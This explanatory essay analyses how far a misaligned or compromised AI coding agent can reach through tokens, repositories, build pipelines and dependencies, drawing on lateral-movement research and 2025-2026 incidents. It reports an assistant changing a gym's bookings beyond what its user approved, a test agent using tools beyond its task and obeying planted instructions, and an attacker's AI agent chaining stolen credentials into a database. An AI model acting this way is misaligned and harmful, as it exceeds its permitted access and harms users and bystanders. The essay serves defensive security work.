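# How shared credentials, repositories and build pipelines determine how far a misaligned or compromised AI agent can reach

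## What sets how far an agent can reach

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a store of source code, over many steps. Companies use agents to write and maintain software, and give them accounts, keys and access to automated systems to do so. If an agent pursues the wrong goal, or an outsider takes it over, this access largely determines how much harm it can do. Security engineers use the term *blast radius* for everything that someone could read, change or destroy from one starting point. The same model has a small blast radius if it can edit only one program and a very large one if it has an administrator's key. An incident in OpenAI's research environment in 2026, which ran through a shared package server, made agents' blast radius a pressing concern.

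Agents already draft a large share of new code. On GitHub, the biggest host of source code, developers submit work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review and accept. More than 40% of the pull requests of September 2026, about 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which took the figures from GitHub's annual Octoverse report. The figures don't show how much of the agents' code people accepted. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of 21 February 2026, some months before the steepest part of the rise. The pull request count is more relevant to reach than the project count, because each draft came from an agent with at least the right to propose a change to somebody's code.

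### What a company gives a coding agent

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug. The company keeps its code in repositories, which are versioned stores of source code, each with its own access rules. The agent gets a working copy of one repository, which it can read and edit freely. To send its edits back, it needs a token, a string that proves identity to a service and carries a set of permissions. Anyone who presents the token gets those permissions. Some tokens allow the agent only to open a pull request, while others also allow it to merge the change into the official code.

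The change then triggers a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and often releases the code. The build also pulls in the project's dependencies, the packages or repositories whose code it uses. A pipeline usually runs on other machines with its own tokens, and it executes what the repository contains, including whatever the agent has just written. So an agent with modest rights can get its code onto a machine with much greater ones. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this privilege amplification: the agent itself may run in an isolated container while the pipelines it starts have production credentials and can deploy software.

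How much of this an agent gets depends on the product and its settings. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is one of the more restricted products. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that it can access only the repository it is working in. GitHub lets it push to a single branch, a line of changes kept apart from the official code, and bars it from approving or merging its own pull requests. By default, the pipeline also doesn't run the agent's code until a person with write access has reviewed it and pressed a button. A company can turn off this requirement, which lets the code run before anyone has read it.

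Goel describes a much looser arrangement, in which the agent runs commands in a container that also holds API keys (tokens for calling other services) and has a network connection to internal systems. Nobody has to hand those keys to the agent. Any command it runs can read them, and Goel's name for such inherited rights is ambient authority. Something similar happened with Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant in which the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in June 2026. As GitGuardian (2026) recounts, a settings file in an untrusted repository could start a process that ran with the developer's live cloud credentials. (GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so it has an interest in the moral of the story. Amazon has fixed the flaw.)

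*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the agent may do without asking. At level 2, a person approves each set of edits, and the agent's reach ends at the repository. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs packages, which extends its reach to the developer's machine, the build server and any connected services. At level 4, a person sees only the finished result, and the agent's reach extends to shared infrastructure and production. The same product can operate at level 2 in one company and level 4 in another, so one can infer little about an agent's reach from the name of its model.

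### Misaligned and compromised agents

A misaligned agent pursues something its operators did not intend, with no outsider directing it. A compromised agent is one that an outsider has taken over or misled, for example through prompt injection, where the agent reads planted text and follows it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which lists attacks on models and planted backdoors separately from the risk of uncompromised models pursuing misaligned objectives.

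Misalignment in this sense can be ordinary. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Its user had wanted a place in a class and had approved none of this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, treated the episode as a case of goal misalignment.

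A misaligned agent and a compromised one inherit the same permissions, because services grant access based on the token. A repository host checks that the token is valid and that it allows the requested action. Nothing in the request shows whether the agent is doing its job, has drifted from it, or is following instructions planted by an outsider. The problem is older than AI agents. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) pointed out that a game of Solitaire needs little more than a window to draw in, yet on common operating systems it runs with all the rights of the user who started it. It could search that user's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

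Goel tested both routes in a small experiment. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had five tools, and Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards. In one scenario, the task needed only file access, but the agent used the more powerful command line in four of the ten runs, with no attacker involved. In another, files in the repository contained planted instructions, and the agent acted on them in nine of ten runs. Ten runs per scenario on a toy setup with a year-old model can't show how often this happens in real companies. In both scenarios, though, the agent used tools it already had and needed no extra permissions.

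The distinction matters more for choosing defences. A filter that strips suspicious text from an agent's input may stop a prompt injection, but it does nothing about an agent that goes wrong on its own. A narrower token limits the agent's reach in both cases. An instruction to be careful is an even weaker limit on reach than the filter, because it removes none of the agent's capabilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties the blast radius to the capabilities an agent effectively has.

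### The reach graph

A reach graph has a dot for every token, repository, pipeline and machine in a company, and an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives control of B. The blast radius of a starting point is everything reachable from it by following any number of arrows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, describes a similar definition from earlier work: all the resources that a subject can access within a permission graph.

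A list of permissions contains only the first step, so the later ones are easy to miss. Miller and Shapiro separate *permission*, what a program may do directly, from *authority*, the effects it can cause directly or through others. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, although no access list mentions him. They also show that if a graph has no path from Bob to the file, his access is reliably ruled out, while a path means only that he might have access, depending on what Alice does.

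Not all dots matter equally, and some starting points are likelier to fall than others. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) puts both into a formula. Each service *v* has a weight *w(v)* for how bad its loss would be, and the blast radius of a starting point *x* is the sum of the weights within reach:

BR(*x*) = Σ *w(v)*, over every *v* reachable from *x*

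Multiplying each BR(*x*) by *p(x)*, the probability that *x* is compromised, and adding up the results gives one figure for a whole design. The formula implies that little should be reachable from the starting points most likely to be compromised, which presumably include an agent that reads text from strangers all day.

### An invented company with 12 repositories

In this invented example, a company has 12 repositories. One holds a library of shared code that 7 others depend on, and those 7 rebuild automatically whenever the library releases a new version. The other 4 do not use the library. "Reaching" a repository here means being able to decide what code goes into the software built from it.

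| The agent's token | Repositories it opens | Repositories within reach |
|---|---|---|
| For one ordinary repository | 1 | 1 |
| For the whole organization | 12 | 12 |
| For the library, with automatic updates | 1 | 8 |
| For the library, with pinned and reviewed updates | 1 | 1, until someone accepts the update |

The library token can give an agent a reach of 8, the library plus its 7 users, even though it opens only one repository. An auditor reading the company's permissions would rate it as harmless as any other single-repository token. If an agent uses it to change the library and the change goes out as a new version, seven pipelines fetch that version and build it into seven other products that the agent has no permission to touch. If one of those pipelines also held the organization-wide token, the agent's code would run alongside that token, and the reach would be 12.

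A project that pins the library keeps building with one fixed version until a person reviews and accepts a newer one. The project still depends on the library, but a bad version reaches it only if that person accepts it. How much protection this gives depends on the review. Approving every update without checking it only delays the spread, and never updating means missing the library's security fixes.

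Security guidance usually asks for *least privilege*, which means giving each user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether this means least permission or least authority. The two differ for the library token, whose permission is about as narrow as it could be but whose authority covers two thirds of the company.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the expected loss from each of these choices. Suppose every repository has weight 1 and its own token, and each token has a 2% chance per year of ending up with an agent that misuses it. With automatic updates, the expected loss is 0.02 × (11 + 8) = 0.38 repositories a year. If updates are pinned and nobody wrongly accepts one, it is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. Adding a single organization-wide token with the same 2% chance of misuse adds another 0.24, as much as all twelve single-repository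 tokens together with pinned updates.

### Potential and realised reach

The table shows *potential reach*, which is what an agent or attacker could access or change from a starting point through the existing connections. *Realised reach* is what they actually accessed or changed in an incident. If the invented company withdrew the bad library version after two of the seven builds, the realised reach would be 3 repositories and the potential reach would still be 8.

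Accounts of incidents mostly give the realised reach, which can make an agent's access look safer than it is. The figure may be small because the barriers held, but it may also be small because someone happened to be watching, or because the attacker wanted only one thing and left. In the gym case, the realised reach was some bookings and one place on a waiting list, which doesn't show what else the assistant could have altered through the same access. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the recovery data lay within the same reachable area as the primary data. Such backups should be counted in the potential reach from the start, whether or not anyone touches them.

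Realised reach can also exceed the potential reach shown on a graph, which means the graph is missing an arrow. Goel's analysis assumes that the infrastructure works as designed. That is reasonable for studying permissions, but a software flaw can connect two systems that no administrator linked. A reach graph shows only the connections its makers know about, and a capable agent may find others.

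### Four kinds of connection

Several kinds of connection recur in the published incidents of 2025 and 2026. Dependencies connect a package to everything that builds with it, often across company borders, so the people who use the package may never have heard of the people who maintain it. Shared repositories put several projects under one set of access rules. The extreme form is the monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects or packages. CI pipelines connect the code in a repository to whatever tokens the build machine holds.

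Shared tokens are probably the hardest of the four to draw, because one token may be valid in many places and needs an arrow leading to it from every place someone has left a copy, such as a settings file, an old log or a build machine that another team also uses.

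## Lateral movement research: how access spreads through a company network

In *lateral movement*, an intruder goes from one system to others inside a network, usually with passwords, keys or tokens found along the way. The classic studies are older than today's AI agents and concern office computers and the people who log in to them. They are still useful for judging an agent's reach because they measured the reach graphs of real organizations, one with almost 200,000 machines.

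### The identity snowball

When Alice logs in to her office computer, the computer receives a ticket that lets it act in her name, so she doesn't have to retype her password for every printer and file server. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket too. If Alice has administrator rights on other machines, the intruder can take those over, collect the tickets of whoever is using them, and use those people's rights to reach more machines. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) named this an identity snowball attack. Once the intruder controls the first machine, the attack needs no flaw in the identity service, because the service has to let a computer act for its user.

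Dunagan and colleagues drew the attack graph of a large, unnamed organization. The graph covered 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are lists of accounts that share permissions. An arrow ran from each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, from each account to its groups, and from accounts and groups to the machines they could administer. The graph had about 4.5 million arrows and used login data from eight and a half days in March 2007.

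The researchers then picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login and followed the arrows from each. An intruder starting on any one of 981 of these machines could reach more than 1,000 others. The researchers withheld exact figures above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the true reach may have been far larger. This count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so a patient intruder eventually gets every ticket. Dunagan and colleagues also tried the assumption most favourable to the defenders, that each ticket disappears right after the login and no login recurs. The median starting machine still led to more than 700 others within a day.

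All of this describes how far an attack could spread. At the time, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large company's internal network.

### Choosing which permissions to remove

An administrator can stop a snowball by deleting arrows, for instance by taking away a group's rights on a server. Choosing which arrows to delete is hard because nobody can review 4.5 million by hand, and people need many of them for their jobs. Heat-ray, the software that Dunagan and colleagues built, looks for a *sparsest cut*, a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. It computes shortest paths from a sample of starting points and counts how many paths cross each arrow. The arrows crossed by many paths are good candidates for removal.

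The administrator accepts or rejects the proposals, and a learning algorithm uses the answers to estimate which other arrows people can do without. The algorithm uses only simple features, such as how many accounts and machines connect to either end of an arrow. Heat-ray then bases its next proposals on these estimates. Ten rounds took less than three hours in total and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable. The number of starting machines that could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a reduction of 96%.

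Dunagan and colleagues attribute the sharp first drop to overly broad group rights. Some machines had granted administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, and the first round made just nine changes to such rights. Another common problem was maintenance scripts that logged in to many machines with the same powerful account, so that control of any one of those machines gave control of all of them. The second problem is probably more relevant to AI agents, which also tend to work through accounts that belong to no particular person. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for mapping attack paths, reports that such non-human identities now outnumber human ones.

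Two simple rules of thumb did much worse than Heat-ray. One removed administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines, and the other restricted each of the most powerful accounts to a single machine. With both rules applied, more than 240 of the 1,000 starting machines could still reach over 1,000 others. Both rules are based only on the direct connections of a group or account, while Heat-ray uses the whole graph.

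The 96% figure is a calculation on the graph that nobody tested against an intruder. The researchers themselves judged which proposals were acceptable, using guidelines they had worked out with the organization's administrators. The study covered only one organization, nearly twenty years ago.

Later work broadly supports the approach but suggests that it helps some networks more than others. In the network studied in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), an intruder could compromise more than half of the machines without precautions. Dividing up access and making individual machines harder to take over greatly reduced that share. In *D2M* (2020), Freitas, Wicker and colleagues used login records from Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory to simulate attacks, and varied how many machines held administrator credentials. In a Microsoft network of 100 machines,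 about 77% of the simulated attacks succeeded with the loosest distribution of credentials and none with the strictest. In the Los Alamos network, which had 14,813 machines and far more connections per machine, about 98% succeeded even with the strictest distribution, so limiting administrator credentials may do little in a densely connected network.

### Detecting movement from login records

Even careful permissions leave some paths open, so companies also try to detect intruders using them. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 784 million logins between internal machines at Dropbox over 15 months. Most were technical noise, such as print jobs, and filtering left about 3.5 million.

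Employees do unusual things all the time, so flagging every unusual login doesn't work at this scale. Hopper, the researchers' detection system, links logins into paths and looks for those where a person switches to credentials that are not their own and reaches a machine they previously had no access to. When the records leave it unclear who made a login, Hopper ranks the possible paths by how rare they are and raises an alert only for the most suspicious.

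Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks (94.5%), with about nine false alerts a day. The best earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alerts to catch the same number. Dropbox knew of no real attacks of this kind in its network, so all but one were simulations. The other was an exercise by Dropbox's own team of professional attackers, and Hopper ranked their path as the most suspicious of the day. Of the 18 attacks Hopper missed, nine were due to errors in the login data and nine looked too much like normal use.

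Hopper was designed for an attacker who makes each move by hand, and it relies on the attacker switching credentials. A misaligned agent that misuses its own token doesn't switch. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that human intruders may not need anyone else's credentials either, if many users have far-reaching rights. They expect companies in that position to gain more security from better permissions than from any detection system. Hopper also ignores routine logins by automated accounts once the security team has approved them. A company that used it alongside AI agents would have to decide carefully which of the agents' logins count as routine.

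### The epidemic threshold

Malware that copies itself spreads somewhat like a disease, and there is a simple mathematical condition under which it dies out. In the basic model, an infected machine infects each of its neighbours at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. The connections form a matrix *A*, with a 1 for each pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, measures how strongly the network as a whole can multiply an infection. If every machine has *d* links, λ is simply *d*. The infection dies out quickly if

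β/δ < 1/λ

To see why, let *xᵢ* be the probability that machine *i* is infected. Infected neighbours raise it by at most β times the sum of their own probabilities, and recovery lowers it by δ*xᵢ*:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* ≤ β Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼxⱼ* − δ*xᵢ*

Infection can grow across the whole network at a rate of at most βλ − δ, which is negative exactly when β/δ is below 1/λ. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved that below this threshold, the expected time until the last infection disappears grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) extended the threshold to a wide range of infection models, including some with immunity or an incubation period.

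Lasting spread is possible above 1/λ but not certain. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) points out that 1/λ is only a lower bound on the exact threshold, although common approximations treat it as the threshold itself. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still defines the threshold as 1/λ.

Three ways of connecting 100 machines show how much the layout matters:

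| Layout of 100 machines | Links | λ | Threshold 1/λ | Machines within reach of one, itself included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected to each other | 4,950 | 99 | about 0.010 | 100 |
| One hub with 99 others | 99 | about 9.95 | about 0.10 | 100 |
| Ten separate groups of ten | 450 | 9 | about 0.11 | 10 |

Suppose an infected machine takes one day on average to recover. In the fully connected network, the malware is sure to die out quickly only if it crosses any given link less than about once every 99 days. In the network split into groups of ten, the limit is about once every nine days, so that network can withstand malware that spreads eleven times as fast.

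### Why the formula misleads for an intruder

The hub network and the ten groups have almost the same threshold, yet an intruder can reach all 100 machines through the hub and only ten in a group. Ganesh and colleagues showed that in a large hub network, malware that spreads at random from a few outer machines will probably die out before it reaches the hub, even at some infection rates above 1/λ. But an intruder on one of those outer machines can go straight to the hub and from there to any other machine.

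Recovery also differs, because cleaning a machine doesn't cancel credentials already copied from it. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) therefore models an intruder who takes over machines one at a time, always succeeds, and never loses a machine. With no recovery, the recovery rate δ is 0, and no infection rate is low enough to make the intrusion die out. The intruder's reach then depends on which machines a path leads to, which is the blast radius. The paper describes ordinary epidemic models as useful for "unthinking" viruses and worms.

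The formula can fail completely when access runs in only one direction. In the invented company, the shared library has an arrow to each of seven other repositories, and none of them has an arrow back. The matrix for these eight repositories has λ = 0 because no path returns to its starting point. Any infection with a positive recovery rate would eventually die out, however fast it spread, but an agent with the library token can still get its code into all eight repositories.

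Freitas and colleagues object that the eigenvalue measures the risk of lateral movement only indirectly, because it contains no information about credentials. In their simulations, intruders who knew the layout of the network generally needed shorter paths than those who moved at random. In the Los Alamos network with the loosest credentials, the two informed strategies took an average of 22 and 18 machines to reach the server that controls access to the network, while random exploration took 45. At the middle level of credentials, however, one of the informed strategies did worse than random exploration. A low eigenvalue still does not guarantee protection against an intruder who can look for a route.

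### An AI agent inside a network in May 2026

On 10 May 2026 an intruder got from one exposed machine to the contents of an internal database, and an AI agent appears to have carried out the later stages. Clark (2026) describes the case in *AI agent at the wheel*, written for Sysdig, which sells intrusion detection. The agent was the attacker's own tool, not one that a company had deployed and lost control of. AI agents had already crossed simulated company networks in tests, but this was the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig had captured. It happened two months before the lateral movement at Hugging Face.

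The path crossed four systems (times in UTC):

1. At 18:23 the intruder used a known flaw to take over a marimo notebook, a programming environment that was open to the internet. The machine held two credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.
2. At 19:26 the intruder began to use these credentials in AWS and soon retrieved a private key from the company's store of secrets.
3. At 19:30 the key opened a bastion server, a gateway to the internal network. A file there contained a database password.
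4. By 19:32 the intruder had used the password to copy the contents of an internal database.

Each system contained the credential for the next, as in an identity snowball, but these were stored keys and passwords rather than the tickets of people who had logged in. Clark mentions no defence that interrupted the intruder.

Sysdig says the intrusion took under an hour, but its timeline runs to 69 minutes. That includes a 48-minute pause between the end of the notebook session and the first use of the cloud credentials. The intruder finished less than six minutes after that first use. The work on the bastion server and the database took 113 seconds, in eight parallel sessions.

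An ordinary script can be as fast as an agent, so speed alone doesn't prove that an agent was involved. Clark argues that something was composing the commands during the intrusion. One block of commands began with a Chinese comment that translates as "See what else we can do." The commands also arranged and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it, and the intruder took passwords and the names of secrets from one step's output and used them in the next. Clark accepts that a well-made human script could have some of these features, but thinks the combination points clearly to an AI agent.

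Clark also emphasizes the database queries, which asked for tables typical of a particular AI application although nothing on the bastion server identified the application. This evidence seems weaker, because the intruder had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before the first of these queries and may have taken the names from it. Reading the list and choosing from it in eight seconds would still fit an agent better than a person. The evidence for an agent is good for the last two minutes and weaker for the rest. A person may well have chosen the target or stepped in during the long pause.

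Sysdig had seen earlier intruders exploit the same flaw and move on with cloud credentials in the same way, but this one adapted at the speed of a script. A person can react to an unexpected file or database but has to read and type, while a prewritten script is fast but tends to fail when the target isn't as expected. Clark sees the change as one of cost more than capability, because attackers no longer have to write a new script for each target, so intrusions of this complexity become cheaper and probably more common.

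This leaves little time for a defence that depends on people reading alerts. An analyst alerted at the first login to the bastion server would have had less than two minutes to act. Hopper might not have raised an alert, because it analyses logins between internal machines, and much of this path ran through a cloud service and a database. Removing the notebook credentials' permission to read the bastion key would have blocked this route however fast the agent worked.

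## How many repositories one access token opens

In the intrusion of May 2026, each stolen credential gave access to one more system. A single GitHub token can give access to thousands of repositories, because it acts for a user's account and may carry all of that account's rights. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured the access provided by 119 GitHub tokens that website owners had exposed, mostly by accident.

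### A search of ten million websites

The HTTP Archive regularly loads millions of popular websites in a browser and stores everything they send. Demir and colleagues searched its September 2025 data, which covered the landing pages of 9.3 million domains (11.9 million sites if subdomains count separately). They used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, to look for strings formatted like credentials. It found about 2 million possible credentials for the 14 services they had chosen, including Amazon's AWS, GitHub, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe.

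Most of these were not credentials. GitHub's format accounted for 1.9 million of them, because the scanner's pattern fits any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, and such strings are common on web pages. To find the working credentials, the researchers sent each service a harmless request that needs a login and noted only whether the service accepted it. 1,748 credentials worked, including the 119 GitHub tokens. They appeared on 9,804 websites, some of which belonged to banks and a national energy provider. The true number of working credentials is higher, since the scanner picked up 557 types of credential and the researchers checked only 14 services.

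About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript files, which a site sends to the visitor's browser. Many credentials got there during the build. A developer writes only the name of a private setting in the source code, and the build tool replaces the name with the actual key in a file that anyone can download. A search of only the source code would have missed these keys.

Arghire reports in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (2026) that public GitHub repositories contained more than 500,000 active credentials. Developers exposed roughly 200,000 of these after GitHub turned on a default check meant to block such uploads.

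### What the 119 tokens opened

Together the GitHub tokens gave write access to 9,720 repositories across 241 accounts, and administrator rights over 7,942 of those repositories. Of the 9,720 repositories, 4,270 were private. Twenty tokens allowed changes to CI workflows, the files that tell a pipeline what to run, and twenty allowed publishing packages. Thirteen gave administrator rights over a whole organization.

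That is an average of about 82 repositories per token, assuming no two tokens open the same repository. Few tokens are likely to be close to that average. One token opened 3,496 repositories, 36% of the total, and without it the average falls to about 53. Some tokens opened none. The paper's text gives no median, but it is probably well below 82 because one token accounts for so much of the total.

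The skew makes sense because a hobbyist with three repositories and an administrator at a large company can each create a token with all their rights, and the two strings look alike. The average is still useful for estimating the total damage if all 119 tokens were misused. It is almost no help to a company that has just found one token in an old log, so somebody has to look up what that token opens.

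Owners can also be wrong about how much access a token gives. One exposed token belonged to a developer whose firmware (built-in software) runs radio transmitters for drones and toys from many manufacturers. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access. Another exposed credential opened the software used by all of a country's major banks, through a shared supplier. Demir and colleagues counted only the repositories a token opens directly, so their figures leave out the drones and the banks' customers.

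The data shows that some tokens in everyday use give extremely broad access, but it doesn't show how much access agents typically have. The researchers do not report whether a person, a script or an agent used each token, and they saw only tokens that had leaked onto a public page and still worked. People who leak tokens may also be careless about permissions, so the sample may overstate how much access a token usually gives. The data predates most of the growth in agents' work on GitHub in 2026.

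### The workflow campaign of October 2026

Between 7 and 9 October 2026, attackers used stolen tokens and more than 500 GitHub accounts to add a credential-stealing workflow to tens of thousands of repositories, according to *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026). The count comes from the security company Socket, which published it while the campaign, called GhostAction, was still going on. The attackers most likely took the tokens from the logs of password-stealing malware or from collections of leaked credentials, rather than with a token-stealing worm such as Shai-Hulud.

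With each stolen token, the attackers could reach every repository the account could write to, along with each repository's pipeline and stored secrets. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes how the attackers expanded from stealing pipeline secrets to also taking cloud and AI credentials that developers had left in the code or its history. These credentials could give access to systems outside GitHub.

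Reach again varied a lot between accounts. The attackers planted the workflow in 27 repositories through the account of a popular game engine's developer, and in 318 repositories in 16 minutes through another developer's account. In an earlier wave in September, GitGuardian counted 772 affected public repositories belonging to 373 users and organizations, or about two each. These figures measure realised reach, and the potential reach of some accounts may have been much larger.

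A planted workflow doesn't always run. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) examined a separate campaign that targeted every repository each stolen token could reach and left more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 accounts. In public repositories, every run the researchers checked was waiting for approval, and none of the malicious code had run. GitHub's hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the attackers succeeded. In the affected organizations, someone was using stolen cloud credentials within hours.

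In a third campaign, in November, attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz reports in *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) that the malicious code ran in more than 1,800 repositories, which is about 3% of the number targeted. So the attackers could write to the tens of thousands of repositories in October, but may have obtained secrets from far fewer. The protection also has a large gap, because 44% of the repositories in Demir and colleagues' sample were private.

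### The LiteLLM master key

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, a program through which other software calls AI models from many companies. Its makers also run AI agents that work on their code, using a separate system, the Agent Platform. On 27 May 2026, a settings file containing this platform's master key was added to one of their public repositories. They soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the October attack to this key, which still worked 136 days after it was exposed.

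On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token the agents used to open pull requests. The agents needed to propose changes to some repositories, but the token was "not scoped down", according to a company statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), and it was tied to the GitHub organization owner's account. It therefore gave the attacker the owner's rights over every repository. The attacker then ran workflows that collected two engineers' tokens.

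Those two tokens were enough to approve a release. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that same week to release more often, and let any two engineers start and approve a release between them. Requiring two people offers little protection when one intruder can collect both their tokens. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

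The malicious version appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, at about 11:39 UTC. An outside researcher reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a count by Wiz that Martin cites in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Automated builds often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected organizations is probably much lower. The block stopped new downloads, but the attacker still had the credentials already stolen. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials gave access to.

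LiteLLM had already been breached in March. Its *security townhall updates* describes plans from that time to isolate the stages of its pipeline and publish with short-lived credentials. Short-lived credentials help against someone who steals a publishing password, but the attacker in October didn't need one because LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. In November LiteLLM also stopped signing its releases with a stored key. Attackers now have one less secret to steal, though a hijacked pipeline could presumably still sign whatever it builds.

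There is no sign that any agent misbehaved here, but a misaligned or compromised agent that could read the platform's GitHub token could have taken the same route. Although the agents' job was to propose changes for others to review, their token could have been used to reach everyone who installed LiteLLM's next release.

### What the remedies remove from the reach graph

Revoking a token removes it and every arrow leading out of it from the graph, but deleting the file in which it leaked doesn't, because anyone with a copy of the token can still use it. LiteLLM's mistake is common. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues began writing to the owners of the websites, about half of the exposed credentials were gone from the pages, but only 26% had stopped working.

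Limiting a token to one repository removes its direct arrows to all the others. Arrows that run through dependencies remain, so the library token in the invented company still has a reach of 8 when updates are automatic. LiteLLM's agents could have done their work with a token that covered only their assigned repositories and had no owner rights. The attacker would then have needed another way to change the release pipeline.

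A token's scope also limits what it can do inside a repository. All the repositories in Demir and colleagues' sample were writable, but only 20 of the 119 tokens could edit workflows. A thief whose token lacks that right can't add a new workflow, though an existing pipeline may still run code the thief adds. Demir and colleagues recommend that services issue every key with minimal rights, so that developers must explicitly request more.

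A short lifetime leaves the arrows where they are but makes them expire. Suppose a token is valid for a time *L*, leaks at a random moment in that period, and a thief first tries it a time *T* after the leak. The chance that it still works is

1 − *T*/*L* if *T* is shorter than *L*, and 0 otherwise

After 136 days, as in the LiteLLM case, a one-year token would still work 63% of the time and a 90-day token would never work. But a thief who tries a one-hour token six minutes after the leak would succeed 90% of the time. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against old leaks but poorly against an intruder who is already inside.

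Short-lived tokens do even less to limit a misaligned agent, which gets a new token whenever the old one expires. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes an agent that can use 60-minute tokens instead of a personal token that someone had to replace every month. The software requests each new token five minutes before the old one expires, so the agent never loses access while it runs. It creates the tokens with a private key. Anyone who copies this key can create more tokens, so the short lifetime gives little protection if the agent can read the key.

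Giving an agent its own identity removes its access to a person's account. At LiteLLM, that account was the most powerful in the organization. With a separate identity, a company can also cut off the agent without locking out an employee, and can see in its logs which changes the agent made. Agents that share one credential, as OpenAI's did in its research environment in 2026, lose much of this benefit because revoking the credential stops all of them at once. A separate identity also needs narrow rights. If LiteLLM had created an account just for its agents but made it an owner of the organization, the attacker would have got just as far.

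## The Shai-Hulud worms: spread through package dependencies

In September and November 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself to new victims) called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code. It combined two of the connections described so far, stolen tokens and dependencies, and once it was running, nobody had to pick its targets.

### How one copy led to the next

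An npm package can include a script that runs automatically when someone installs it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) had already pointed out that such scripts run with the installing user's permissions. Shai-Hulud hid in these scripts. When a developer or a build server installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the packages that token could publish and released them as new versions. Some of the people who installed those versions also had npm tokens, so the worm could spread further.

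Two multipliers drive this growth: the number of packages each maintainer can publish and the number of machines that install each package. Suppose *n* machines install a poisoned package before someone removes it, a share *q* of them hold a working publishing token, and each token opens *k* packages. While few packages are infected, each poisoned one leads on average to

R = *n* × *q* × *k*

new ones. The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

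If 1,000 machines install each poisoned package, 0.2% of them hold a token and each token opens 4.5 packages, then each poisoned package leads to 9 more (R = 9), and the third round adds 729. If each token opened only one package, R would be 2 and the third round would add 8. If npm removed poisoned packages so quickly that only 100 machines installed each one, R would be 0.9. The 1,000 machines and the 0.2% are invented, but 4.5 is roughly the average number of packages per maintainer that Zimmermann and colleagues found for 2018. Most maintainers had a few packages, while some had more than 100.

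### The waves of September and November 2025

GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the first wave on 14 September. Wiz (2025) thinks the attackers started with GitHub tokens stolen in the s1ngularity attack in late August. *Shai-Hulud* (ramimac, 2025) says they may also have reused npm tokens from the worm's early victims, so the September wave may not have spread entirely on its own. With a GitHub token, the worm also copied an organization's private repositories into public ones and added a secret-stealing workflow to every repository it could write to.

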